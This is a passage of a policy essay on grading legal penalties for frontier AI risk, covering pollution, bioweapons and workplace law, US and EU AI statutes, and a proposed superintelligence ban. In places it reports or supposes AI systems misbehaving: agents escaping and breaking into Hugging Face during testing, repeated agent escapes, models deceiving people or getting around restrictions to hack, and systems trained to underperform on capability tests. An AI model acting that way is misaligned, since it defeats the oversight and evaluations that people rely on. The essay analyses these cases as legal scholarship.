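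In Shavell's analysis, officials who don't know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed may do better to wait for an injury before punishing anyone, because the injury is evidence of the danger. Acting early works best when the state knows more than the people it regulates, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers haven't. Frontier developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, which favours waiting. But the state can't usefully wait for a disaster that nobody could pay for. Shavell suggests that this is why governments regulate the safety of theatres and nuclear plants in advance.

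Ranking two projects by risk takes less knowledge than measuring the risk of either. Project B is clearly more dangerous than the same project with a working switch, whether its chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Weil's punitive damages, by contrast, depend directly on the estimated probability. Different kinds of system, such as one that is good at biology and one that is good at hacking, are harder to compare, and their grades will rest on expert judgement.

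Courts will sometimes choose the wrong grade. Polinsky and Shavell show that if courts acquit guilty people with probability a and convict innocent people with probability b, a penalty's deterrent effect is multiplied by 1 − a − b. The same arithmetic applies to grades, so if courts put the worse offence in the lower grade 20 per cent of the time and the lesser offence in the higher grade equally often, the gap between the expected sentences falls by 40 per cent.

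Four grades spaced five years apart stop working if courts make any mistakes, because each gap is only just wide enough. Two grades at 10 and 20 years have an expected gap of four years, twice what is needed, so they still work if courts misjudge a quarter of cases in each direction. A law should therefore have fewer grades when the danger is harder to measure reliably.

Punishing dangerous acts can also mean far more cases. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now if they had to judge every act that could lead to an ordinary accident, since most dangerous acts harm nobody. This is much less of a problem for frontier AI because only a few companies develop it. A few hundred inspectors might be able to watch all of them closely, whereas police could not watch every driver that way.

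### Vague rules and rules that companies can game

A crime of "creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophe" would leave developers guessing about what it covers. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and a careful company might abandon useful work to avoid any risk of breaking it. Legislators can avoid this by defining the lower grades as specific acts, such as running more than a certain number of copies without a tested shutdown system. They can keep broader wording for the top grade and apply it only to people who knew about the danger. Someone who has read a warning from their own safety team has less reason to complain that the law was unclear.

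Specific rules are easier to evade. If the penalty jumps when a system reaches a certain score on a hacking test, a developer has an incentive to keep the score just below that level. This is harmless, and even desirable, if a lower score means less danger. But the developer could also train the system to do badly on the test while keeping the ability. A threshold based on computing power has a similar weakness, since a developer can often get the same ability with less of it.

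*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company then couldn't escape the rules by keeping each model slightly below a regulatory threshold or by splitting one system into several. The proposal determines who has to obey the rules, but not how serious a breach is. Grading breaches would still require some measure of danger, and the regulator would have to change its tests often and keep some of them secret. Small companies that reached the frontier cheaply could also fall outside the law.

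### Risks that the scale leaves out

A list of forbidden acts suggests that everything else is allowed. If running a system without a shutdown switch is a crime, a developer may conclude that running one with a switch is fine, although project C still had a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A developer may also decide that a forbidden project is worth a short prison sentence.

Some of this is unavoidable, since even the best schedule in Mookherjee and Png's model leaves very minor acts unpunished. Risks that add up are a larger worry. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who meet a required standard of care pay for the precautions but not for the harm they still cause, so they do too much of the activity. Someone who has fitted the right emissions control to a car still pollutes with every mile. Similarly, a developer might release ten systems that all pass the tests but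 each have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Their combined expected harm is $10 billion, the same as project C's, but nobody has committed an offence.

Polinsky and Shavell also describe a factory whose regulator can easily check that it has a scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) but not whether anyone keeps the scrubber clean. A shutdown switch could be neglected in the same way. Liability for harm covers everything a company does, including what inspectors never see, so it should stay in force alongside the conduct offences. A statute can state that obeying the safety rules is no defence when victims sue. For harms that the company can pay for, liability then covers most of what the conduct offences miss. For larger harms, the regulator has to limit the total risk directly, for instance by counting systems together when deciding which grade applies.

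### Protecting developers who look for danger

Society depends heavily on AI developers to find the dangers in their own systems. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this dependence makes liability after harm inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. A badly drafted conduct offence could have the same perverse effect, because the company that tests most thoroughly would produce the most evidence against itself.

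Suppose the penalty is 5 years in prison for skipping a required test and 15 for releasing a system after a bad result. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected sentences are two years and six years. A manager who is determined to release the system whatever the result faces an expected two years for skipping the test, or six years multiplied by the chance of a bad result for running it. If that chance is more than one in three, skipping the test gives the shorter expected sentence. The managers who most suspect that their system is dangerous therefore have the strongest reason not to test it.

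The remedy is to impose the same 15-year sentence on anyone who suspected a danger and avoided finding out. Many courts already treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Discovering a danger should never itself be an offence. A developer that discovers one and then stops or fixes the system should not be punished because of the test result, and might deserve credit for reporting it.

Slabe's defence of reasonable precautions would also protect careful companies. The company would have to prove the defence, but only on the balance of probabilities, and Slabe reasons that the company holds the evidence. A rule that convicted careful and careless developers alike would discourage useful work and make a conviction less shameful. The case for leaving the burden of proof with the prosecution is stronger for individual managers who could go to prison for 20 years. Leaving it there would lower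 the chance of conviction below 40 per cent and leave room for fewer grades.

### Why reckless endangerment law is a poor fit

Many American states already make it a crime to recklessly endanger others, even if no one is harmed. The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced state laws since 1962, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Prosecutors can use such laws against people who fire guns towards houses or race through crowded streets.

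A prosecutor who charged an AI executive would first have to show that the risk was substantial. Project B might have a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, but any one person's chance of dying would be only 1 in 800,000. A court could consider the risk substantial if it looked at the first figure, but negligible if it looked at the second. Judges and juries are also more used to assessing dangers that have killed people before, and nobody has statistics on how often research systems cause global disasters.

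The risk must also be unjustifiable. A developer will say that its system could cure diseases and that a rival would build a worse one. It may add that every other leading company takes similar risks. A court doesn't have to accept common practice as an excuse, but that common practice makes it harder to prove a gross departure from normal behaviour.

The executive must also have known about the risk. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, notes that where the law requires proof that someone acted knowingly or wilfully, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge that a result was certain, and some people in the industry have spoken openly about the danger. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade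 above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Statements like this show awareness of a general danger, but they don't prove that a particular executive knew a particular release was dangerous. Someone who works on reducing a risk also isn't obviously disregarding it. And if prosecutors relied on these statements, employees would stop making them.

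Even a successful prosecution would provide little marginal deterrence. The Model Penal Code treats reckless endangerment as a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, whether it endangers one person or a billion. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected sentence is less than five months. Some states impose heavier penalties for extreme indifference to human life, but those penalties don't rise with the number of people at risk.

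### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed an international crime, postericide, for the top of such a scale. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", so a person could commit it even if nobody died.

The prohibited conduct is creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could quickly kill most people or everyone. A prosecutor would have to prove that the act was of a type that creates or worsens such a mechanism, but not what that particular act would have caused. McKinnon compares this to drunk driving, where a driver over the limit is guilty even if they would have got home safely. Legislators set the limit by looking at how often drivers at each alcohol level kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

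McKinnon found no offence of creating a danger in international criminal law, though torture is a crime whatever it leads to. Existing offences also require intention, so punishing recklessness would be a second innovation. A government or a large company would usually carry out the conduct, and since international courts try individuals, they would also need a rule for deciding which members of the organisation are guilty. McKinnon argues that going this far is justified because near extinction would destroy the security of living and future people on a vast scale, and international criminal law already exists to protect people from comparable harm.

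To deal with risks that nobody can measure, McKinnon uses a test from the philosopher Henry Shue. Once the probability of a disaster passes a minimum, people may ignore its exact value if the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and the likelihood is significant because they understand how the disaster would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. Climate change fits this test fairly well, but AI fits it less well because McKinnon places it among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. Evidence about AI has grown since 2017, but a defendant could still argue that nobody understands how an AI disaster would happen in enough detail to justify a conviction.

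A later proposal, *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, would create a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. This crime is easier to define and condemn. It would cover a terrorist who used AI to spread a deadly virus, but not a developer who hoped for the best and accepted a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone.

Postericide would create one very large step in penalties. It would not cover conduct that endangered only a million people, so a developer could avoid the charge by scaling back a project. An offender already willing to threaten humanity's survival would face the same charge however high the odds of extinction. One step may be enough if the aim is to keep developers below the threshold for the charge, as long as national laws grade the lesser risks.

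The chance of conviction is a bigger obstacle. The International Criminal Court has no inspectors in AI laboratories, and the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are not members. If an executive had a 2 per cent chance of a 40-year sentence, the expected sentence would be less than ten months. A national regulator with a 40 per cent chance of catching the same executive could match that expected sentence with a two-year term.

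## Graded offences in pollution, weapons, workplace and AI law

The grades in the previous section were invented, but legislatures have been writing similar schedules for decades. How much marginal deterrence each schedule can provide depends on what triggers the penalty, how many grades there are, and how serious an offence must be before the penalty stops rising.

### Water pollution in the United States

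The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to discharge pollutants into American waters without a permit or in breach of one. The offence has three main grades, shown here with the maximum penalties for a first conviction.

| Offence | Longest sentence | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | 1 year | $25,000 a day |
| Knowing violation | 3 years | $50,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | 15 years | $250,000, or $1 million for an organisation |

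Knowing endangerment means committing a knowing violation while aware that it puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Negligent violations, knowing violations and knowing endangerment are all conduct offences, so a conviction doesn't require anyone to have fallen ill. A knowing violation carries two more years in prison than a negligent one, and knowing endangerment carries twelve more than a knowing violation. The prison term doesn't rise with the number of people endangered, so a manager who knowingly endangers one swimmer faces the same 15 years as a manager who endangers a city.

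The fines match the seriousness of the offence less closely. A company that knowingly breaks its permit for 21 days can owe $1.05 million, which is more than the listed fine for endangering lives. Prosecutors can avoid this result by charging both offences.

Judges have also made the most serious offence hard to prove. In *United States v. Villegas* (1991), a jury convicted a laboratory owner who had left vials of human blood, some of it infected with hepatitis B, beside the Hudson River. The trial judge threw out the endangerment convictions because prosecutors had not proved that the owner knew death or serious injury was highly probable. Under that test, an executive who knew an AI system had a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people could not be convicted of endangerment. A graded AI law would therefore have to state that a small chance of a vast disaster counts as a grave danger.

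An individual is guilty of knowing endangerment only if they were actually aware of the danger. Congress anticipated that some managers would prefer not to know, so it let prosecutors prove awareness partly by showing that the person took steps to avoid the information.

Fines can also grow with the offence. Under a general federal statute, a court can fine a convicted offender up to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused. Marginal deterrence depends on the gain, which a court can use even if the crime caused no loss. But a fine of twice the gain removes the expected profit only if the chance of conviction is at least one-half. At the 40 per cent chance used in the previous section, the expected fine is 80 per cent of the gain, so the offender can still expect a profit.

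The Clean Water Act sets a civil penalty for oil spills that rises with every barrel. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 for gross negligence. A judge found BP grossly negligent and put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, for a maximum of about $13.7 billion. BP settled the claim for $5.5 billion. A spill twice the size would have doubled the maximum, so the penalty a company faces stops rising only when it runs out of money. But the penalty applies only after a spill, and AI accidents have no obvious unit, like the barrel, for scaling a penalty.

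Polluters appear to respond to fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of American pulp and paper mills by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, found that one additional fine cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills began to take the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect. This is good evidence for absolute deterrence, but the study didn't test whether mills choose lesser violations when the penalties for worse ones are higher.

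### Biological weapons

American law on biological weapons grades offences mainly by what a person has and what they mean to do with it.

| Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Possessing a listed dangerous agent without registering | Up to 5 years |
| Possessing any biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies | Up to 10 years |
| Making or possessing an agent for use as a weapon | Any term up to life |
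| Making or possessing smallpox virus without government authority | 25 years to life |
| Using smallpox virus, or possessing it and threatening to use it | 30 years to life |
| A smallpox offence that causes a death | Life |

Most of these offences are complete before anyone is infected, and Congress didn't need to estimate the probability of an outbreak. Smallpox spreads from person to person and most people have no immunity, so Congress put it in a separate category, regardless of the owner's intentions.

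Making an anthrax weapon carries a maximum of life in prison, which left no longer prison term for smallpox, so Congress set a higher minimum for smallpox, of 25 years. If judges typically gave 15 years for an anthrax weapon, choosing smallpox would add at least ten. Because those ten years would come at the end of the sentence, an offender who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would count them as equivalent to 3.7 years served now. An AI law could also use a higher minimum to punish its most serious offence more heavily without lengthening the maximum sentence.

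High minimum sentences are risky when the definition of the offence is unclear. The smallpox provision, passed in 2004, covers derivatives of the virus that share more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Some scientists feared that it also covered related viruses used in vaccine research, since these share much of the same sequence. The Justice Department concluded in 2008 that the law was narrower than they had feared, but until then a researcher who guessed wrong could have faced 25 years in prison.

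The 10-year offence is difficult in a different way because it depends on whether a purpose is peaceful. In 2004 the FBI investigated the artist Steven Kurtz for suspected bioterrorism. He kept harmless bacteria for exhibitions. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

Penalties for smallpox offences stop increasing after the first death, so someone who releases the virus faces life in prison whether it kills one person or ten million. So few people commit these crimes that nobody can measure whether the graded penalties affect what offenders choose to do.

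### Workplace safety in England

English workplace safety law comes closest to the grid in the previous section. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer that exposes workers or the public to an avoidable risk commits an offence even if nobody is hurt. The Act sets no maximum fine in the higher courts. Since 2016, judges have followed a guideline from the Sentencing Council, which advises courts in England and Wales.

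The judge first chooses one of four levels of culpability, from minor lapses to deliberate breaches, and then one of four harm categories, based on how bad the injury could have been and how likely it was. The company's annual turnover determines which table of fines applies. These are the starting points for a company with a turnover of £50 million or more.

| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
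|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

Each starting point has a range around it, and the highest range ends at £10 million. For a business with a turnover below £2 million, the worst offence starts at £250,000. Linking fines to turnover makes sense for marginal deterrence, because a larger company usually saves more by cutting corners. If turnover is far above £50 million, the judge can go beyond the range. In a bad enough case, the judge may impose a fine that puts the company out of business.

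Courts use the guideline even when nobody is hurt. In 2016 a judge fined the oil company ConocoPhillips £3 million for gas leaks that could have killed workers on a North Sea platform.

The guideline would work poorly for rare catastrophes. Its most serious level of harm is death or a life-changing injury, with no separate level for many deaths. A high likelihood of that harm puts an offence in category 1, but a low likelihood puts it in category 3, alongside a high likelihood of a minor injury. If the offence exposed many people, the judge can move it up a category or increase the fine within the range. A developer whose system had a small chance of killing a million people might therefore start in the same category as a factory whose machines regularly bruise workers' hands, and end up only one category higher.

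This is reasonable for a factory, where accidents seldom kill more than a few people. An AI version would need several levels for harms worse than a single death. It would also need longer prison sentences, because an individual convicted under the 1974 Act faces at most two years.

The guideline increased fines. In cases brought by Britain's safety regulator, total fines rose from about £39 million in the year to March 2016 to about £70 million the following year, even though convictions fell. The number of workers killed each year stayed between about 135 and 150 for the next three years. There is no sign of a large effect on deaths in these figures, but with no similar country for comparison, it is hard to tell whether deaths would have risen without the higher fines.

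### AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

Like the pollution and workplace laws, the main laws on frontier AI punish conduct before any harm occurs, but their penalties hardly increase with the danger.

| Law | Main triggers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a safety plan, follow it or report an incident; making false statements | $1 million per violation |
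| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures and false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any breach of the duties on these models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In California, a court must set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, so some grading is possible below the cap. But severity can add at most $1 million. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty for the worst violation is at most $400,000 more than for the mildest. That might influence whether a company finishes a report on time, but it can't influence a choice between two research programmes whose profits differ by billions of dollars, unless each programme would involve thousands of separate violations.

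SB 53 also punishes developers for breaking safety plans they write themselves. A company that promises a working shutdown switch and fails to build one can owe a penalty, while a company that never promised one may owe nothing. The penalty therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, although publishing the plans exposes weak promises to criticism.

New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets one maximum fine for a developer's first violation and a higher one for later violations. A developer can therefore be fined three times as much for a second late document as for a first failure to control a dangerous system. The legislature's original version set much higher maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul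 negotiated changes that reduced the fines and brought the law much closer to California's.

European fines are large enough to matter to AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, or an expected €480 million if the chance of detection is 40 per cent. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so it could fine one company 0.1 per cent of turnover for poor documentation and another the full 3 per cent for ignoring a risk of catastrophe.

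Under the EU AI Act, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations generally have extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale accidents, but breaching these duties doesn't raise the maximum fine. Other breaches of the Act carry higher or lower maximums. A company that uses AI for a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can be fined up to 7 per cent of its turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to control a model that could cause a global disaster.

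The Commission's power to take a model off the European market may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. If a quarter of the developer's €40 billion in sales came from Europe, losing access for a year would cost it up to €10 billion. The Commission could add a grade of penalty above the fines by reserving this measure for the most dangerous breaches.

### Twenty years for any violation

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with much heavier penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence broadly to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system.

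The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies would later need a charter to build or sell advanced systems. They would also have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

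A third prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six warning signs of superintelligence, which the bill calls precursor characteristics. These include the ability to greatly speed up AI research, hack into computers, deceive people, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Sanders and Casar's summary lists the same penalties for violating or trying to evade any of these pauses and prohibitions. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, this means the company would be forced to dissolve, losing its charter and permanently ceasing business.

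The trigger is well chosen, because prosecutors could act before a disaster that might destroy the courts. But the summary lists no lesser penalty for a lesser violation. A company that trained a fairly ordinary model during the pause would face the same maximum as one that built a system able to overthrow the government. The Clean Water Act separates careless offenders from deliberate ones, but the bill applies its criminal penalties to both reckless and intentional violations, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

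### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies have admitted they don't fully understand their systems and have already lost control of some. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July. The office adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if safety fell behind, and accuses them of racing ahead instead. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

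These reasons support a compulsory ban with a severe penalty, but they don't explain why every violation should carry the same one. The sponsors cite existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons to justify the length of the sentence, but American law grades nuclear offences. Supporting a foreign terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme carries up to 20 years, while making a nuclear weapon carries 25 years to life. Using or threatening to use one raises the minimum to 30 years, and causing a death makes life imprisonment mandatory. The comparison therefore supports a more steeply graded schedule than the one in the bill.

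A better argument for the single maximum is that the smaller violations lead to the larger one. Nobody is likely to build superintelligence without first training an advanced model, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company that breaks the pause may build superintelligence by accident. A heavy penalty for the lesser offence can then prevent some of the greater ones, as with the robberies that end in unplanned killings.

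The single maximum penalty also works if it deters everyone. Suppose dissolution would cost a company's owners $500 billion and the chance of conviction is 40 per cent. The expected loss is $200 billion, so a company that would gain $20 billion from breaking the pause and $150 billion from building superintelligence would do neither. Lowering the penalty for breaking the pause could only weaken deterrence.

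Grading starts to help when superintelligence is worth more than $200 billion to the company. At $210 billion, if building it and breaking the pause carry the same penalty, the company builds it and comes out $10 billion ahead. If the fine for breaking the pause were instead below $25 billion, the company would expect to pay less than $10 billion for that offence and keep more than $10 billion of its $20 billion gain, so it would settle for the lesser violation. Above $220 billion, the company would build superintelligence even if breaking the pause were legal.

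In this example, grading changes the company's choice only within a $20 billion band, the same size as its gain from breaking the pause. So the case for grading is fairly weak for a company that would never have violated the bill otherwise, unless the lesser violation is very profitable. Superintelligence could be worth trillions of dollars to its owner, in which case the government would have to stop the project directly.

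### Developers already over the line

The case for grading penalties is much stronger when a company has already committed a violation. If it can't undo the offence and already faces dissolution, a worse violation adds nothing to the penalty, so even a small extra profit makes it worthwhile.

Many companies could be in that position from the start. Reason notes that the sponsors' own press release attributes two of the precursor characteristics to current models: the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers and to automate AI research. The bill counts any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor and doesn't define recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution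 to the research. Reason considers it debatable whether that counts as speeding up research "greatly", but says "automate" already covers it.

A broad definition and a single maximum penalty do more damage together than either would alone. The definition covers ordinary products, and the single maximum leaves no heavier penalty for more serious offences. Under Sanders and Casar's plan, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could bring an existing model back within the law. A clear promise not to prosecute companies that cooperate would again give them something to lose.

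### How the bill could be graded

Congress could keep the 20-year maximum for the worst violations and set shorter maximums for the rest. This version uses the four grades that fit at a 40 per cent chance of detection.

| Violation | Maximum in the sponsors' summary | Possible graded maximum | Expected sentence at the graded maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an advanced model during the pause | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
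| Developing a system with a dangerous precursor characteristic | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Releasing such a system | 20 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| Building superintelligence | 20 years | 20 years | 8 years |

A manager for whom breaking the pause is worth three years in prison would obey the bill as it stands, because the expected sentence is eight years, but would break the pause under this version. This is a serious drawback if breaking the pause often leads to superintelligence. Congress could reduce it by spending more on inspections, since an 80 per cent chance of detection would double every expected sentence in the last column.

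The corporate penalty can be graded more finely. For a company worth $500 billion, Congress could set fines of $25 billion, $100 billion and $250 billion for the first three violations, with dissolution as the final penalty. Even dissolution might be less severe than it seems, because the owners may still receive what is left after the company sells its computers and pays its debts, and its engineers could join a new firm. Destroying the forbidden system under the new department's supervision is a more direct remedy.

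Judges could do some of the grading, because a penalty of "up to 20 years" allows any shorter sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines already grade pollution offences, recommending longer terms when an offence is likely to kill someone. But the guidelines are only advisory, and managers would have to guess how judges would treat a new crime. If the aim is to influence decisions before they are made, the law itself should set the penalty for each grade of offence.

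These details may never matter, because Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November, Casar proposed a shorter bill dealing only with recursive self-improvement, which he thought could attract some Republicans. A narrower ban would be easier to define, but it would still need graded offences, because using AI to fix errors in training code is a much smaller step than letting it design its successor without supervision.

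### Failing to prevent harm

Prosecutors have struggled to convict companies for dangerous technology under existing law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and ignored the danger to save money. The jury acquitted Ford, which had faced a maximum fine of only $30,000. In Arizona, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead.

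Warnings can make a conviction easier. Just Security contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or were out of control. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. An AI developer that had logged 30 escapes by its agents would be in a much worse position than one whose agents caused the disaster in their first escape.

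Slabe proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm above a threshold, with a defence of having taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not need to find a guilty executive. The offence would apply to a company that developed and deployed the AI system, and internal use would count as deployment.

The model is a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. American law has partial precedents. The Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees, and wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering is a federal crime.

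Slabe considered two alternatives. Courts could treat an AI system like an employee, so that its acts counted as the company's, but then a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Courts would also have to determine what the system or the company intended. The second alternative, strict criminal liability, would avoid the question of intent, but the Supreme Court has mostly limited it to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

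Slabe's offence has a single threshold and no schedule of fines. The British offence it draws on carries an unlimited fine, so a judge could raise the fine with the harm until the company was insolvent. The defence could also create marginal deterrence if courts expect more precautions for greater dangers. A company running a system that could cause a global disaster might have to prove that it had a tested shutdown switch, while one selling a customer-service chatbot would not.

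This works best for accidents that a company can survive. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm and the fine would be $5 billion. If a court would accept a $100 million safety programme as reasonable, the programme would save the company $500 million in expected fines. For the research system in the earlier examples, the fine adds no incentive, because the victims' claims would bankrupt the developer with or without a shutdown switch, unless reasonable precautions also protected it from those claims.

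Prison for the managers responsible would add some deterrence. Slabe, who helped introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, writes that officers there can receive up to 25 years when negligence causes a death. But a sentence imposed only after a rare disaster adds little deterrence, because managers are unlikely ever to face it. To deter more, the law would have to make it an offence to omit the precaution, whether or not a disaster follows, as English workplace law does.

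Slabe also values remedies other than fines. A court could order a company to withdraw a model or disable one of its abilities, or put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme. These measures work even after a modest accident, when a fine proportionate to the harm would be trivial, and they can reduce the larger risk that the accident revealed. Slabe accepts that offences like this rarely lead to convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

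### Federal drafts with one threshold

Anthropic's draft federal bill would rely on blocking dangerous releases. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a power to stop the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. These thresholds are almost the same as those in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

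A power to block releases needs fewer grades than a criminal penalty because it takes the dangerous option away from the company. One threshold is enough if officials can identify every model above it and companies obey orders not to release them. But this power does not prevent harm before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The word "imminently" may also cause the same trouble as in the Clean Water Act. A 1 per cent chance of killing a million people within five years is an enormous risk, but officials might struggle to call it imminent.

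The order also needs a penalty for defying it, and a company is likely to gain more from defiance when the blocked model is more capable. A $1 million fine would not stop a company from releasing a product worth $10 billion. If the penalty were the same for every blocked model, a company that had decided to ignore the regulator would have no legal reason to release the safer of two blocked models.

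In September 2026, senators were also discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Like Slabe's defence, this duty could become stricter as the danger grows, even under a single penalty. It would work much better if the penalty for a breach also increased with the danger.

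Legislators could do this by adding thresholds above the first. For a company worth $500 billion, they might set fines of $5 billion for creating an unreasonable risk to more than 50 people, $25 billion for more than 50,000 and $125 billion for more than 50 million. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would rise by $8 billion from the first level to the second and by $40 billion from the second to the third. Officials would have to judge how many people a failure could plausibly kill or injure, but only to within a factor of a thousand.

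## Stopping, reporting and repairing after an offence has begun

A developer may learn how dangerous a model is only after releasing it. If the release was illegal, the company has already committed one offence and must decide whether to withdraw the model, tell the authorities or carry on. Its decision depends on how much the penalty could still increase. If it already faces the maximum, it can't be punished more for carrying on, just as a murderer serving life can't be given a longer sentence for another crime.

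Suppose a company releases a model without a safety evaluation that the law requires. The fine is $10 billion, the maximum, and regulators have a 40 per cent chance of finding out. Three months later, the company's staff discover that the model can help an amateur make a deadly virus. Keeping the model on sale would earn another $2 billion.

The table compares this flat law with a graded one. Under the graded law, the fine for the release is $4 billion. It rises to $10 billion if the company keeps the model on sale after discovering such a danger, and falls to $1.5 billion if the company withdraws the model and reports itself.

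| What the company does next | Expected result, flat law | Expected result, graded law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling and says nothing | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Withdraws the model and says nothing | −$4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Withdraws the model and reports itself | −$10 billion | −$1.5 billion |

Under the flat law, the company does best by carrying on and worst by reporting. The graded law reverses that order.

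Carrying on has some costs even under the flat law. More months on sale might raise the chance of detection from 40 to 50 per cent, which adds $1 billion to the expected fine. If the company is worth $500 billion and the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company, the expected loss is another $500 million. These costs total $1.5 billion, which is still less than the $2 billion in earnings.

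The graded law cuts the expected fine for an illegal release from $4 billion to $1.5 billion, so some companies that would have waited for the evaluation will now skip it. Like the lower fine for the waste hauliers, the graded law is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Attempts and turning back

Criminal law has the same problem with attempts. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, explains why a state should punish people who try to do harm and fail. Punishing them raises the chance that anyone who tries will face a sanction, and it costs less than catching more of those who succeed. If a court knows how much harm an attempt could have done and how likely that harm was, the sanction can be as heavy as for causing the harm. A less dangerous attempt may need a lighter sanction.

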